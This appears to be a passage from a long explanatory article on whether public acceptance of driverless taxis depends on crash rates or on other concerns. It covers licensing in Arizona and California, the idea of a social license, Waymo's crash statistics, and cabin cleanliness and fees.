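# Public objections to driverless cars beyond crash rates, and what they suggest for advanced AI

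## How driverless taxis are licensed and what a social license is

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives through ordinary traffic with no human driver on board. Passengers summon it with a phone app. Arizona and California were the first American states where the public could buy a ride, and by late 2026 robotaxis in the United States were making more than half a million trips a week. Their operators report far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have on comparable roads. Cities and states have nonetheless refused or restricted the cars over lost jobs, local control, surveillance and driving errors that hurt nobody, and some riders dislike dirty cabins or fear being alone with a stranger. Companies, officials and scholars disagree about how much public acceptance depends on the crash record and how much on these other complaints. Their disagreement bears on AI more widely because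 robotaxis are among the first AI systems that people meet in the street without having chosen to use them.

### The car and the staff behind it

Every robotaxi has an automated driving system, the sensors, computers and software that drive the car. Most developers combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measure the distance to nearby objects with radio waves and laser pulses. Tesla uses only cameras. In many systems, one part of the software works out where the car is, another identifies the people and vehicles around it, another predicts where they will go, and the last plans a path and operates the steering and brakes. Other developers train a single model that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Either way, the system works only under conditions the developer has chosen in advance, usually within a mapped area of one city, often excluding snow and sometimes freeways.

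*Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 article in the *Southern California Law Review* co-written by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, points out that all the cars in a company's fleet run copies of the same system. In a sense they all have the same driver, which matters for public reaction. Engineers can correct a fault in every car, but any fault they introduce also affects the whole fleet. Robotaxis still have trouble in unusual situations. They have got stuck on a flooded road in Phoenix, made an illegal U-turn at a police sobriety checkpoint and, in China, fallen into a construction pit.

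When the software can't confidently choose what to do, the car can call for remote assistance from staff in a distant center, who look at the scene, suggest a path, talk to the passenger or deal with the police. In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere steers the car. The Chinese company Baidu uses this as needed on freeways. In late 2023 the cars of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, needed remote assistance every four to five miles, and the company employed 1.5 operations workers for each vehicle. These figures come from one early service that has since closed, so they are a poor guide to a fleet in 2026, but people still have to clean, charge, advise and retrieve the cars.

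The cameras that guide the car also record the street, and most robotaxis film the cabin too. The companies decide how much of this footage to store unless the law requires otherwise.

### The service in late 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, dominates the American market. It reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Las Vegas became its fifteenth US city in September (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur*), and the company lists fifteen more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It also plans to open in London and Tokyo. The market-research firm Sacra estimates that Waymo provided more than 500,000 trips a week in early November. Sacra counts fourteen cities rather than fifteen, and its figure is rougher than the one California publishes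 from the companies' own filings. Those filings show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If both numbers are roughly right, about two thirds of Waymo's trips take place in California, so a decision by California officials affects far more of the business than the number of cities suggests.

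Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Investors put $16 billion into the company in February, and lenders provided another $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter. A fleet five times as large needs many more streets, so Waymo will need consent, formal or informal, from many more places.

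Waymo's American rivals are smaller. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds its own vehicle, in which passengers face each other, and has sold rides in Las Vegas since August. Nevada has recently cleared Tesla and Uber to put several thousand more robotaxis on its roads. Tesla opened its first service in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, an employee who watched the road and could step in. China has several operators, including Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu says it can build a complete robotaxi for less than $30,000, whereas a co-chief executive of Waymo said in 2024 that the equipment on one of its cars could cost as much as $100,000.

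### Who can say no

In the United States, the federal government has long set safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and write the rules of the road. A robotaxi is both a vehicle and a driver, so it falls under both federal and state authority. Anyone who wants to stop it must first find out whether they have power over the vehicle or the driver.

Under a 1966 statute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can write performance standards, investigate, and seek recalls. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards. Unlike European authorities, NHTSA does not inspect new models before sale. A company that adds a driving system to a car that already meets the standards generally needs no federal permission, but one with an unconventional design may need an exemption, such as the one NHTSA granted Zoox in August 2025. NHTSA has never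 written a standard for how well an automated system must drive. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes, and it presses for recalls when it sees a worrying pattern. These recalls are often software updates sent over the air. Waymo issued recalls after one of its cars hit a pickup truck that was being towed and another hit a telephone pole. The federal government can therefore get a robotaxi corrected, or ground one it considers defective, but it plays almost no part in deciding whether a city such as Denver or Boston gets the service.

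States decide how to license driverless taxis, and their rules differ widely. Arizona asks a company for a plan that tells the police how to deal with its vehicles and for a written statement that the cars comply with federal standards and can obey traffic law. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors had detected her, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. The governor suspended Uber's testing but kept the state's light approach.

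California licenses driverless taxis through two agencies, which assess different things. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) assesses whether the car can drive. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. To get a deployment permit, an applicant must certify that the car has a two-way link to remote staff, report its test mileage and crashes, and show that the applicant could pay a $5 million court judgment. The DMV can refuse the permit based on that record or revoke it later. In 2026 it was rewriting these rules.

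The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry the public for money. It regulated hired vehicles before robotaxis existed, and it adapted its rules in steps. It allowed free pilot rides in 2018, set rules for paid service in 2020, and let Cruise and Waymo charge fares in San Francisco in August 2023. A company needs its DMV permit before it can apply. It must then file a plan that explains how it will protect riders from other riders and from people outside the car, how a rider can reach staff, and how it handles complaints. These requirements go beyond driving skill. To get a license in at least one state, then, a company must already address some of the worries people have about being alone in a driverless car.

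Each agency is a veto point, meaning it can stop a deployment on its own. Cruise lost its permits within three months of its approval. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then moved off again with her pinned underneath. Cruise told regulators and the press about the first impacts but not the dragging. When the DMV learned the rest, it suspended the company's permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC then suspended its own permit, and General Motors closed the service in December 2024. Because the crash and the concealment came together, it is hard to tell which one harmed the company. Smith told the US Senate in February 2026 that a company's trustworthiness is the best proxy for the safety of its cars. He also consults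 for the State of California, but the Cruise case fits his claim well.

City governments have no role in this chain, though for most of the twentieth century they controlled taxis. Many capped the number of cabs, fixed the fares, and required drivers to take any passenger to any neighborhood. Uber and Lyft broke this arrangement in the 2010s. In many states they bypassed city councils and went to the legislature, which created a new category of ride-hailing company under state rules and often barred cities from adding their own, a step lawyers call preemption. Arizona and California then built their robotaxi rules on the ride-hailing ones, which kept cities excluded. San Francisco may tax robotaxi rides to fund its transport system, but it cannot refuse the cars. Under a 2024 statute, police may cite driverless cars for traffic violations, which California law had given them no explicit way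 to do before. Whether cities should get back the power to refuse the cars is still disputed.

### Permission that nobody signs

Waymo needs two California permits to charge legally for rides in Los Angeles. The permits don't determine whether residents will tolerate the cars. This kind of continuing, informal consent from the public and the groups an activity affects is usually called a social license.

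The phrase "social license" comes from mining. Writers usually credit Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian company Placer Dome, who used it in discussions with the World Bank in 1997. A year earlier, waste from a mine that Placer Dome partly owned had choked a river on the Philippine island of Marinduque. Mining companies were learning that a valid government permit did not keep a mine open if the people living beside it blocked the road. The phrase later spread to forestry, wind farms and gas drilling, and then to data and technology. In England, the National Health Service had legal authority for care.data, a scheme to pool patients' records from family doctors. Doctors and patients objected, and the service paused the scheme in 2014 and abandoned it in 2016. In a 2015 medical ethics paper, Pam Carter, Graeme Laurie and Mary Dixon-Woods attributed the trouble to the lack of a social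 license, even though the scheme was lawful.

A social license has no issuer, date or conditions, and no court hears appeals about it. A company can claim to have one because customers keep coming, while an opponent claims the public has withdrawn it because forty people came to a meeting, and neither can prove the other wrong. John Owen and Deanna Kemp, who study mining communities, also argued in 2013 that companies tend to use the phrase to mean only that nobody is openly protesting, which spares them from asking what the neighbors want. People still use the phrase because something did stop care.data, a lawful scheme, and "license" names it about as well as any other word. But the word only describes the outcome. To explain it, one still has to show who objected, what they objected to, and which body with power acted on the objection.

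Robotaxis also raise the question of whose consent counts. Half a million trips a week are good evidence that riders are content, but almost no evidence of what everyone else thinks. In *A constructive role for social science in the development of automated vehicles*, Cohen, Stilgoe and colleagues (2020) criticized research on public attitudes for treating the public as customers. Much of this research borrows a model that psychologists had used to predict whether employees would adopt new tools at work, based on how useful and easy to use they found them. Yet most people first encounter a self-driving car as pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers, who get no say in whether it is there. Cohen and colleagues also point out that survey respondents picture different things when they hear "automated vehicle", and that what they say often fails to match what they later do.

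### Three kinds of objection

Supporters of self-driving cars often answer every complaint by comparing crash rates, the number of crashes of a given severity per million miles. Elon Musk told a critical journalist to "do the bloody math": by his reckoning, Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, would have saved half a million lives a year if every car had carried it. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, an essay published in early 2018 in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that this calculation leaves out things the public may reasonably care about. New technology changes streets and cities, and somebody has to choose how. It also has winners and losers. And people judge some risks by more than their size, so they don't dismiss an airliner crash just because flying is safer than driving.

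A simple way to sort the complaints is to ask what would have to change for the person making them to be satisfied.

Fewer crashes would satisfy some people who oppose robotaxis. Anyone who opposes them because one might kill a pedestrian, as the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, has a crash-rate objection. People who accept that the average crash rate is good but still dread a death that no engineer can explain also have a crash-rate objection. The label fits them less well because no published rate would reassure them, but it still applies because a car that never crashed would.

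Other objections are conduct objections, which concern how the car behaves in traffic when no crash results. Better behavior on the road would satisfy them. San Francisco's officials complained in 2023 that their police and firefighters did not know what to do when an empty robotaxi blocked traffic or an emergency vehicle. A stalled car in front of a fire engine can do harm without hitting anyone, and the incident may never enter the crash statistics.

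Some objections to driverless taxis, called non-performance objections, would remain even if the cars drove flawlessly. A taxi driver who expects to lose a living to driverless cars, for example, has more to fear from a perfect robotaxi than from a clumsy one. Complaints about dirt, crime by other people, surveillance and political identity also belong in this category.

Complaints about empty cars are only partly conduct objections. Hubbard reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, as cars travel to the next fare or back to a depot. Some cars wait in illegal parking spots between fares, and Waymo has been ticketed for it. But a street full of empty cars can look like bad behavior to residents even when every car is driving perfectly. The remedy for that would be a charge on empty miles or a cap on the fleet, which software engineers can't impose.

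## Crash rates as the test

A city that caps its robotaxi fleet to reduce the number of empty cars also leaves more trips to human drivers, who crash more often. People who judge robotaxis by their crash rate think the other objections overlook the resulting crashes. They believe governments should allow a car that crashes less than human drivers do. They argue that anyone who keeps it off the road over jobs, traffic or dislike of the company bears some responsibility for the people hurt in the meantime.

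### The argument from lives saved

Nearly 40,000 Americans died on the roads in 2024. In The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, the journalist Kelsey Piper calculates that cutting these deaths by 80% would save more than 31,000 lives a year, more than ending all homicides in the country would. Piper calls self-driving cars a cure and thinks it is absurd to refuse a cure out of dislike for AI. Piper also wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, so this view does not come from general enthusiasm for AI.

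Piper's argument holds even if the other objections are reasonable, as long as they have remedies that leave the cars on the road. If robotaxis add to congestion, a city can charge for road use. If people fear that driverless cars will become compulsory, the law can keep letting them drive. Piper accepts that drivers will lose work, as laundry workers did to the washing machine, but thinks the trade is worthwhile. Driverless cars would even let courts be stricter with drunk and reckless drivers, whom judges now allow to keep driving because they have no other way to get to work.

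Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analyzed Waymo's data on nearly 100 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), he found 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. In *The New York Times*, Slotkin concluded that driverless cars had reached the point at which doctors would end a drug trial early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo.

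In Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier set this beside an opposing argument, also from medicine. One writer, who co-wrote the book *Driving Intelligence*, argues that regulators would have halted any drug trial with so many deaths, and that a drug company could not excuse them by pointing out that cancer kills people anyway. But trial monitors compare deaths among treated and untreated patients, and they are alarmed when more die with the drug than without it. Waymo's record would pass such a comparison, at least on injuries. Slotkin's medical comparison is weaker on other points. Patients in a trial have agreed to take part, are randomly assigned to receive the drug or not, and have their results monitored by people independent of the manufacturer. Pedestrians in Phoenix did not agree to take part, and most of the figures come from Waymo.

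The argument counts against delay as well as refusal. Waymo points to a study by RAND, a research organization, that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, early release prevented more harm. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, agrees that using the cars to save lives may be a moral duty, but points out that they could kill different people. If human drivers would have killed seven people and driverless cars kill five, the five need not be among the seven, and some of them might have survived had they been driving themselves. Bonnefon thinks this trade between different people is probably acceptable.

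### How the comparison works

The comparison requires crash counts and mileage for both robotaxis and human drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It builds the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then weights the benchmark toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

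The human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury is 3.77 per million miles, so human drivers would have had about 1,023 such crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's rate was 0.67 per million miles, or about 182 crashes over the same distance. That is 841 fewer, which is the 82% reduction Waymo publishes. Chance could easily shift a count of 182 by 25 or so in either direction, but that is far too little to close the gap. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the same method gives about 58 expected crashes and about three observed, a reduction of 95%.

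Crash rates are easy to miscalculate. In 2022 the American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles driven. Robotaxi companies count each of their own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the correct comparison. Using the first makes robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are. Waymo also raises its benchmark for human drivers because they fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark for injury crashes falls to roughly 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction to about 74%. The correction favors Waymo slightly, but most of the reduction remains without it.

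The most useful outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports and removed the crashes that a reasonable person would not have taken to the police, rather than adding the crashes that people leave unreported. They counted any crash that set off an airbag, but a passenger's complaint of pain was not enough if the passenger left the scene. This left 22% of 736 crashes. Sixty-four of those involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

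IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an injury crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The results by city, which also include crashes that only damaged property, varied more. Crash rates were 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, and they were 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can both be right because they count different crashes, but anyone who quotes the 90% figure should know about the 35% one.

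### Why deaths are harder to compare

Piper's figure of 31,000 lives is an extrapolation from injuries to deaths. Deaths are so rare that we can learn little about them directly, even from Waymo's mileage. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, calculates how much driving it would take to measure the death rate.

Suppose human drivers kill R people per mile. If a robotaxi were exactly as dangerous, the chance of its covering n miles without a death would be (1 − R) multiplied by itself n times, which for a very small R is almost the same as e^(−Rn). A long run without a death therefore becomes harder and harder to put down to luck. To have confidence C that the car is safer, the chance of such a lucky run must fall to 1 − C. Solving for the distance gives:

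n = −ln(1 − C) / R

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that confidence level, the distance is about 3 divided by the death rate, or 275 million miles.

Waymo has now driven farther than that. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet added about 51 million in the next three months, or nearly four million a week. At that pace it passed 275 million in early July and had probably reached about 360 million by early December. But the formula assumes that nobody has died. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, in Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, records a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo as it pulled into a parking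 lot and landed in front of another car. The Waymo may not have been to blame, but the human benchmark includes blameless drivers too. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be only about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none about a fifth of the time. The human rate is a rough guide, because it covers every American road, including rural highways that Waymo doesn't use. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to publish a separate comparison for deaths. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes fatal crashes but totals only about three, so at most a few could have been fatal. Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software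 avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, though Waymo designed both the software and the test.

Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring it to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Industry estimates were in the same range. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists five billion miles from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye, for different sizes of improvement. It criticizes all such models for using statistics that work badly when crashes are few. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need about a billion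 miles before anyone knew how deaths would turn out. At four million miles a week, it would get there in about three years, and sooner if the fleet grows as planned.

Koopman also considers the RAND calculation dated, as Peter Ladkin's reply to him on a mailing list for safety engineers shows (Ladkin, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). The formula assumes that the driver never changes and that all miles are alike, yet Waymo keeps revising its software and moving into new cities. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that developers could not drive enough test miles to prove their cars safe before releasing them, has held up better. Driving the 275 million miles would take 100 cars running day and night about 12.5 years. Waymo got its miles by carrying passengers, and the officials who first let it do so had no record on deaths to judge by and little on injuries. Officials can use crash rates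 to decide whether a fleet should stay on the road or grow, but they have to base the first permit on something else.

### The benchmark and the data

Ren Zaro Fitzgerald, in Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), argues that beating American drivers is too low a standard. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock noted that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Waymo replies that it wants to know what its cars change on the streets as they are, including the drunk drivers. It would also like to compare its cars with sober drivers or taxi drivers, but nobody publishes how many miles they drive. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have made one stricter comparison, over 25 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars, and 90% lower than for recent models, which have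 better safety equipment.

By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars. If excluding drunk and distracted drivers halved the benchmark crash rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower. The choice of benchmark therefore changes the size of Waymo's advantage a good deal but is unlikely to erase it. The comparison is less informative about conditions it doesn't cover. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the published rates leave out freeways. Waymo also cannot adjust for time of day, though late-night driving is more dangerous.

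The second complaint is that the data come from a company with a stake in the answer. The law requires Waymo to report its crashes, and the company lets anyone download the list. But Waymo writes the descriptions itself, and it volunteers the mileage, without which the IIHS team could not have calculated a rate. Cruise's concealment of the dragging in 2023 is the obvious reason for caution. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, another road user ran into it in some other way. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in four the fault was mixed or unclear. The main evidence for this is Waymo's own account of each crash, but it would be hard to invent 48 rear-end collisions because the other drivers' insurers could dispute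 them.

Those two crashes without contact show a gap in the method. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not supposed to use freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. No vehicle hit the Waymo. The company's comparison leaves out crashes of this kind because the police records behind the benchmark also omit vehicles that weren't hit. This treats both sides the same way, but a car that tends to stop in bad places could cause crashes that aren't counted in its own rate.

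Other companies disclose too little for anyone to apply the test to them. Tesla redacts the narrative from its crash reports, and no company except Waymo gives IIHS its driverless mileage. A city that wanted to admit robotaxis on their crash record alone could judge only Waymo. The IIHS researchers warn that even this may not last, because reading the reports by hand will become impossible as the fleets grow.

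### More miles, larger fleets and other remedies

A safer car can still cause more harm if people use it more. Bonnefon gives the example of cars that kill five people per billion miles where human drivers kill seven. If people travel twice as far because they don't have to drive, deaths rise from seven to ten. Streetsblog reports that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do.

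Waymo answers that its cars would have to raise total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it thinks unrealistic. That calculation is incomplete because it leaves out what the new miles replace. Waymo's injury rate is about 18% of the human one, so injuries fall if more than 18 of every 100 Waymo miles replace miles that a person would have driven, and rise if fewer do. Empty miles replace nothing directly, though human taxis also drive around empty. Someone who switches from a bus to a robotaxi adds to the risk, and Streetsblog cites a finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. At present most robotaxi rides probably replace Uber rides or private car trips, so robotaxis very likely reduce injuries overall. Cheap rides could change that, and the traffic itself remains a problem even where nobody gets hurt.

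Neil Buchanan, a legal scholar, doubts that driverless cars will stay as safe once companies lose their early caution. In Dorf on Law's *It's Not Just the Tech*, he writes that a driverless car limited to 10 miles per hour and wrapped in two feet of padding would already be almost perfectly safe. Nobody will build it, because a car's safety depends on how much money and speed its makers will give up. Companies now lose money on heavily equipped cars, and Buchanan expects them to remove equipment and lobby against rules once the public stops worrying.

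So far Waymo's figures show no such decline. The reduction in injury crashes was 80% at about 100 million miles in mid-2025 and 82% at 271 million a year later. These totals are cumulative, but well over half of the miles came in that final year, so a marked deterioration would have shown. Waymo is only one company, with rich backers and every reason to be careful, so its record can't settle what a price war would do. Growth also brings a risk that the usual statistics handle badly. In early April 2026 Baidu's robotaxis stopped all over the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes followed. The calculations above treat crashes as independent events, whereas one fault in shared software can cause many on the same day.

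Other critics accept the safety figures but deny that driverless cars are the best way to make roads safer. The New Republic lists roundabouts, street lighting, speed enforcement and closer crosswalks, all cheap and proven. Buchanan asks what the country gives up when public money goes into roads for driverless cars instead of trains and buses. Waymo replies that private investors pay for its cars and that a city can build roundabouts as well. That is a good answer as long as cities don't spend money on the cars. But it doesn't help Piper's argument much, because Waymo is still small. It has a few thousand cars in a country with 285 million registered vehicles, and they drive about 200 million miles a year. At the national rate, human drivers would kill about two people over that distance. A city that refuses Waymo today therefore causes very few extra deaths, although by Waymo's figures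 the whole service prevents about 600 injury crashes a year. Saving Piper's 31,000 lives would require replacing nearly all human driving. The moral argument is much stronger against a permanent ban that stops the technology from growing than against a city that waits a year.

### How much safer people want the machine to be

Even if governments judged driverless cars by their crash rates, the public might require a different level of safety. Bonnefon, the psychologist Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan surveyed 3,000 Americans about this. They asked roughly a thousand of them what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Ninety-three percent thought they were at least 10% safer than the average driver, and most thought accidents would fall by two-thirds or three-quarters. The answers hardly varied by sex, age, education or politics.

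Some of those people could be right. A few terrible drivers cause a disproportionate share of crashes, which worsens the average enough that most drivers can beat it. To rule this out, the researchers asked another thousand people to place themselves on a scale from the worst driver in the country to the best. More than 80% put themselves in the better half, and a majority in the best quarter, so they can't all be right. Five percent chose the very top of the scale.

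People wanted a driverless car to be at least as safe as they believed they were as drivers. The few who thought they were 10% better than average would accept a car that was also 10% better than average. Those who rated themselves 70% to 95% better wanted a car that eliminated about 90% of accidents. These results suggest that few people would buy a car that prevented 30% of crashes, even though it would save many lives.

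Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, review a 2020 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people also required machines to be much safer than human drivers. Rafe and Das then used a national Pew Research Center survey to test whether fear of human drivers makes people prefer AI ones. Other things being equal, people who thought driving in their community was dangerous rated AI driving slightly better. But they were also warier of AI in general, which lowered their ratings by nearly as much. These are only correlations from a single point in time, but they suggest that describing the dangers of human drivers, as Piper does, may win over fewer people than one would expect.

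Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan's *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017) offers several explanations for public distrust of driverless cars. People judge a risk to be larger when an example comes easily to mind (the availability heuristic) and when it arouses strong feeling (the affect heuristic). Every major news organization covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, while none of that year's 40,200 other road deaths in the United States got such attention. People also lose faith faster in an algorithm that errs than in a person who makes the same mistake (algorithm aversion). Overconfidence in their own driving makes the machine look worse by comparison. Passengers cannot see why the car does what it does, so they notice its rare failures and miss the many dangers it avoids.

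The three also described a conflict over whom the car should protect. In earlier experiments, people thought it right for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but wanted to buy one that protected its passenger. They advised companies to prepare the public for accidents and never to promise perfection. They suggested that officials use "fear placebos," visible and cheap gestures that calm people without giving up the benefits. This advice assumes that the fears are mistaken, which is fair for someone who overrates their own driving. It is less fair for a pedestrian who asks why a company may put them at risk at all, because reassurance about the size of the risk doesn't answer that question.

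These experiments are about buying or riding in a car instead of driving oneself. A taxi passenger already isn't driving, and might instead compare the robotaxi with an ordinary taxi driver. Most people surveyed wanted reductions somewhere between half and 90%, and Waymo now reports reductions of 82% for injuries and 95% for serious ones. If the crash rate were all that held people back, most of them should by now be close to satisfied with a Waymo.

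## Cleanliness and personal safety in a car with no driver

Passengers can't notice an 82% reduction in injury crashes from their own rides, because such crashes are rare with or without a human driver. Waymo's cars drive roughly nine miles for each trip, counting the miles they drive empty. At Waymo's published rate, about one trip in 165,000 involves an injury crash, compared with about one in 30,000 at the human benchmark. Someone who rides twice a week would wait about 1,600 years for an injury crash in a Waymo and nearly 300 years with a human driver.

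A rider could find vomit on the seat within the first month of using robotaxis, which is the main reason to think people accept or reject them by what happens in the cabin. A passenger who has a filthy or frightening ride stops using the service and tells other people why. In *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2026) surveyed 336 people in Wuhan, where Baidu runs a large driverless service. Of those who answered, 59% agreed that seeing friends and family use robotaxis made them more inclined to choose one.

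### The driver's other jobs

Taxi drivers do a lot of work besides driving, and robotaxi companies have had to find substitutes for it.

| What a driver does | What replaces it | Where the substitute is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the car between fares | Cleaning fees, reports from riders, depot workers | The next passenger may be the one who finds the mess |
| Deters bad behavior by being there | Cabin cameras, fees, the threat of losing an account | The penalty comes after the ride |
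| Witnesses what happens | Video | Somebody has to look at it |
| Helps a sick, drunk or frightened passenger | Call buttons, remote staff, 911 | Staff can talk but can't touch anyone |
| Refuses a passenger | Age limits and rules for account holders | The wrong person may already be aboard |

Driverless cars rely on cameras for much of their cleanliness and safety enforcement, which takes away some of riders' privacy. Cameras can also lead to odd results. *Waymo Robotaxi Drives Law-Breaking Riders Straight To Police* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Waymo delivered two troublesome teenagers to a California police department. A human driver might have turned them away at the curb.

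Drivers do some jobs so small that people notice them only when nobody does them. When robotaxi passengers forget to close the door, the companies have to pay nearby gig workers to shut it. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a Bloomberg report from July 2026, describes this and gives the fullest account of life in the cabins.

### How dirty the cabins get, and how much riders mind

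Passengers have vomited in robotaxis, spilled drinks, and left behind beer cans, fries and cracked eggs. At least two have given birth in one. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a contractor who had worked at Waymo's San Francisco depots. According to Jalopnik's summary of the interview, *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, each depot has about 70 workers, and cleaners constantly have to wipe up vomit and feces. The interview appeared in the *Bay Area Current*, which calls the cars "job stealers on wheels" and is hardly neutral. But a job advertisement from Moove, Waymo's fleet partner in Miami, makes the account easier to believe, because it lists vomit, blood and spills among the things a cleaner must deal with. None of this shows how often passengers soil the cars, or whether human-driven taxis are any cleaner.

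The companies try to make passengers pay for the mess. Tesla charges $50 for spilled food or heavy dirt and $150 for smoking or bodily waste. Waymo charges $50 if riders report their own mess during the ride and $100 the first time they don't, so reporting a first mess saves money only for riders who think they would probably be caught. Waymo makes getting caught more likely by asking the next rider to report a dirty car and by letting its staff check the cabin cameras. After the first unreported mess, the fee can rise to the full cost of cleaning, and Waymo may also take action against the rider's account.

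A mess that nobody reports can stay in the car until it goes back to a depot to charge. During the pandemic, Waymo told riders that its support team checked every vehicle remotely after every ride. Bloomberg has more recently reported only that staff can use the cameras for cleanliness checks. Sarah Vasile, a frequent rider in Los Angeles, has found trash and alcohol in the cars but still thinks robotaxis are cleaner than most cabs with drivers. She once stepped in dog dirt just before her Waymo arrived, and called support to tell them. The agent said the car would go to its depot after her trip and didn't charge her.

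Researchers have hardly measured how much cleanliness matters to passengers compared with price, waiting and crashes. The closest evidence is an experiment by Yin, Cherchi and colleagues, reported in *The roles of perceived personal safety and perceived vehicle safety*. They asked 509 people in Newcastle, England, in 2022 and 544 in Toronto in 2023 to choose repeatedly between driverless and ordinary taxis that varied in fare, waiting time, journey time and customer rating. In Newcastle, the estimated weights were 0.434 for the better of two ratings, −0.446 for each extra pound of fare and −0.108 for each extra minute of waiting, so the better rating was worth about £1 off the fare or four minutes less waiting. In Toronto it was worth a little over two Canadian dollars, or between five and six minutes. A rating covers everything about a ride, so this suggests that ordinary differences in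 cleanliness count for less than a modest change in price. We can infer little from it about a cabin someone has just been sick in.

Price also matters a lot in Wuhan. Baidu's fares there were roughly a third of ordinary taxi fares, and 60% of the people Cai and Wang surveyed had ridden in one of its cars. Almost three quarters found the rides comfortable, but only 36% said they would keep riding often if the fare matched or slightly exceeded a taxi's, and 34% said they wouldn't. Cai and Wang also report that "cost sensitivity" was the strongest predictor of how often people chose a robotaxi, but their own figures don't support this. The estimate has a t value of 0.44, and researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. The direct answers about fares are better evidence that price matters. The survey didn't ask about cleanliness.

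### Sharing the car with a stranger

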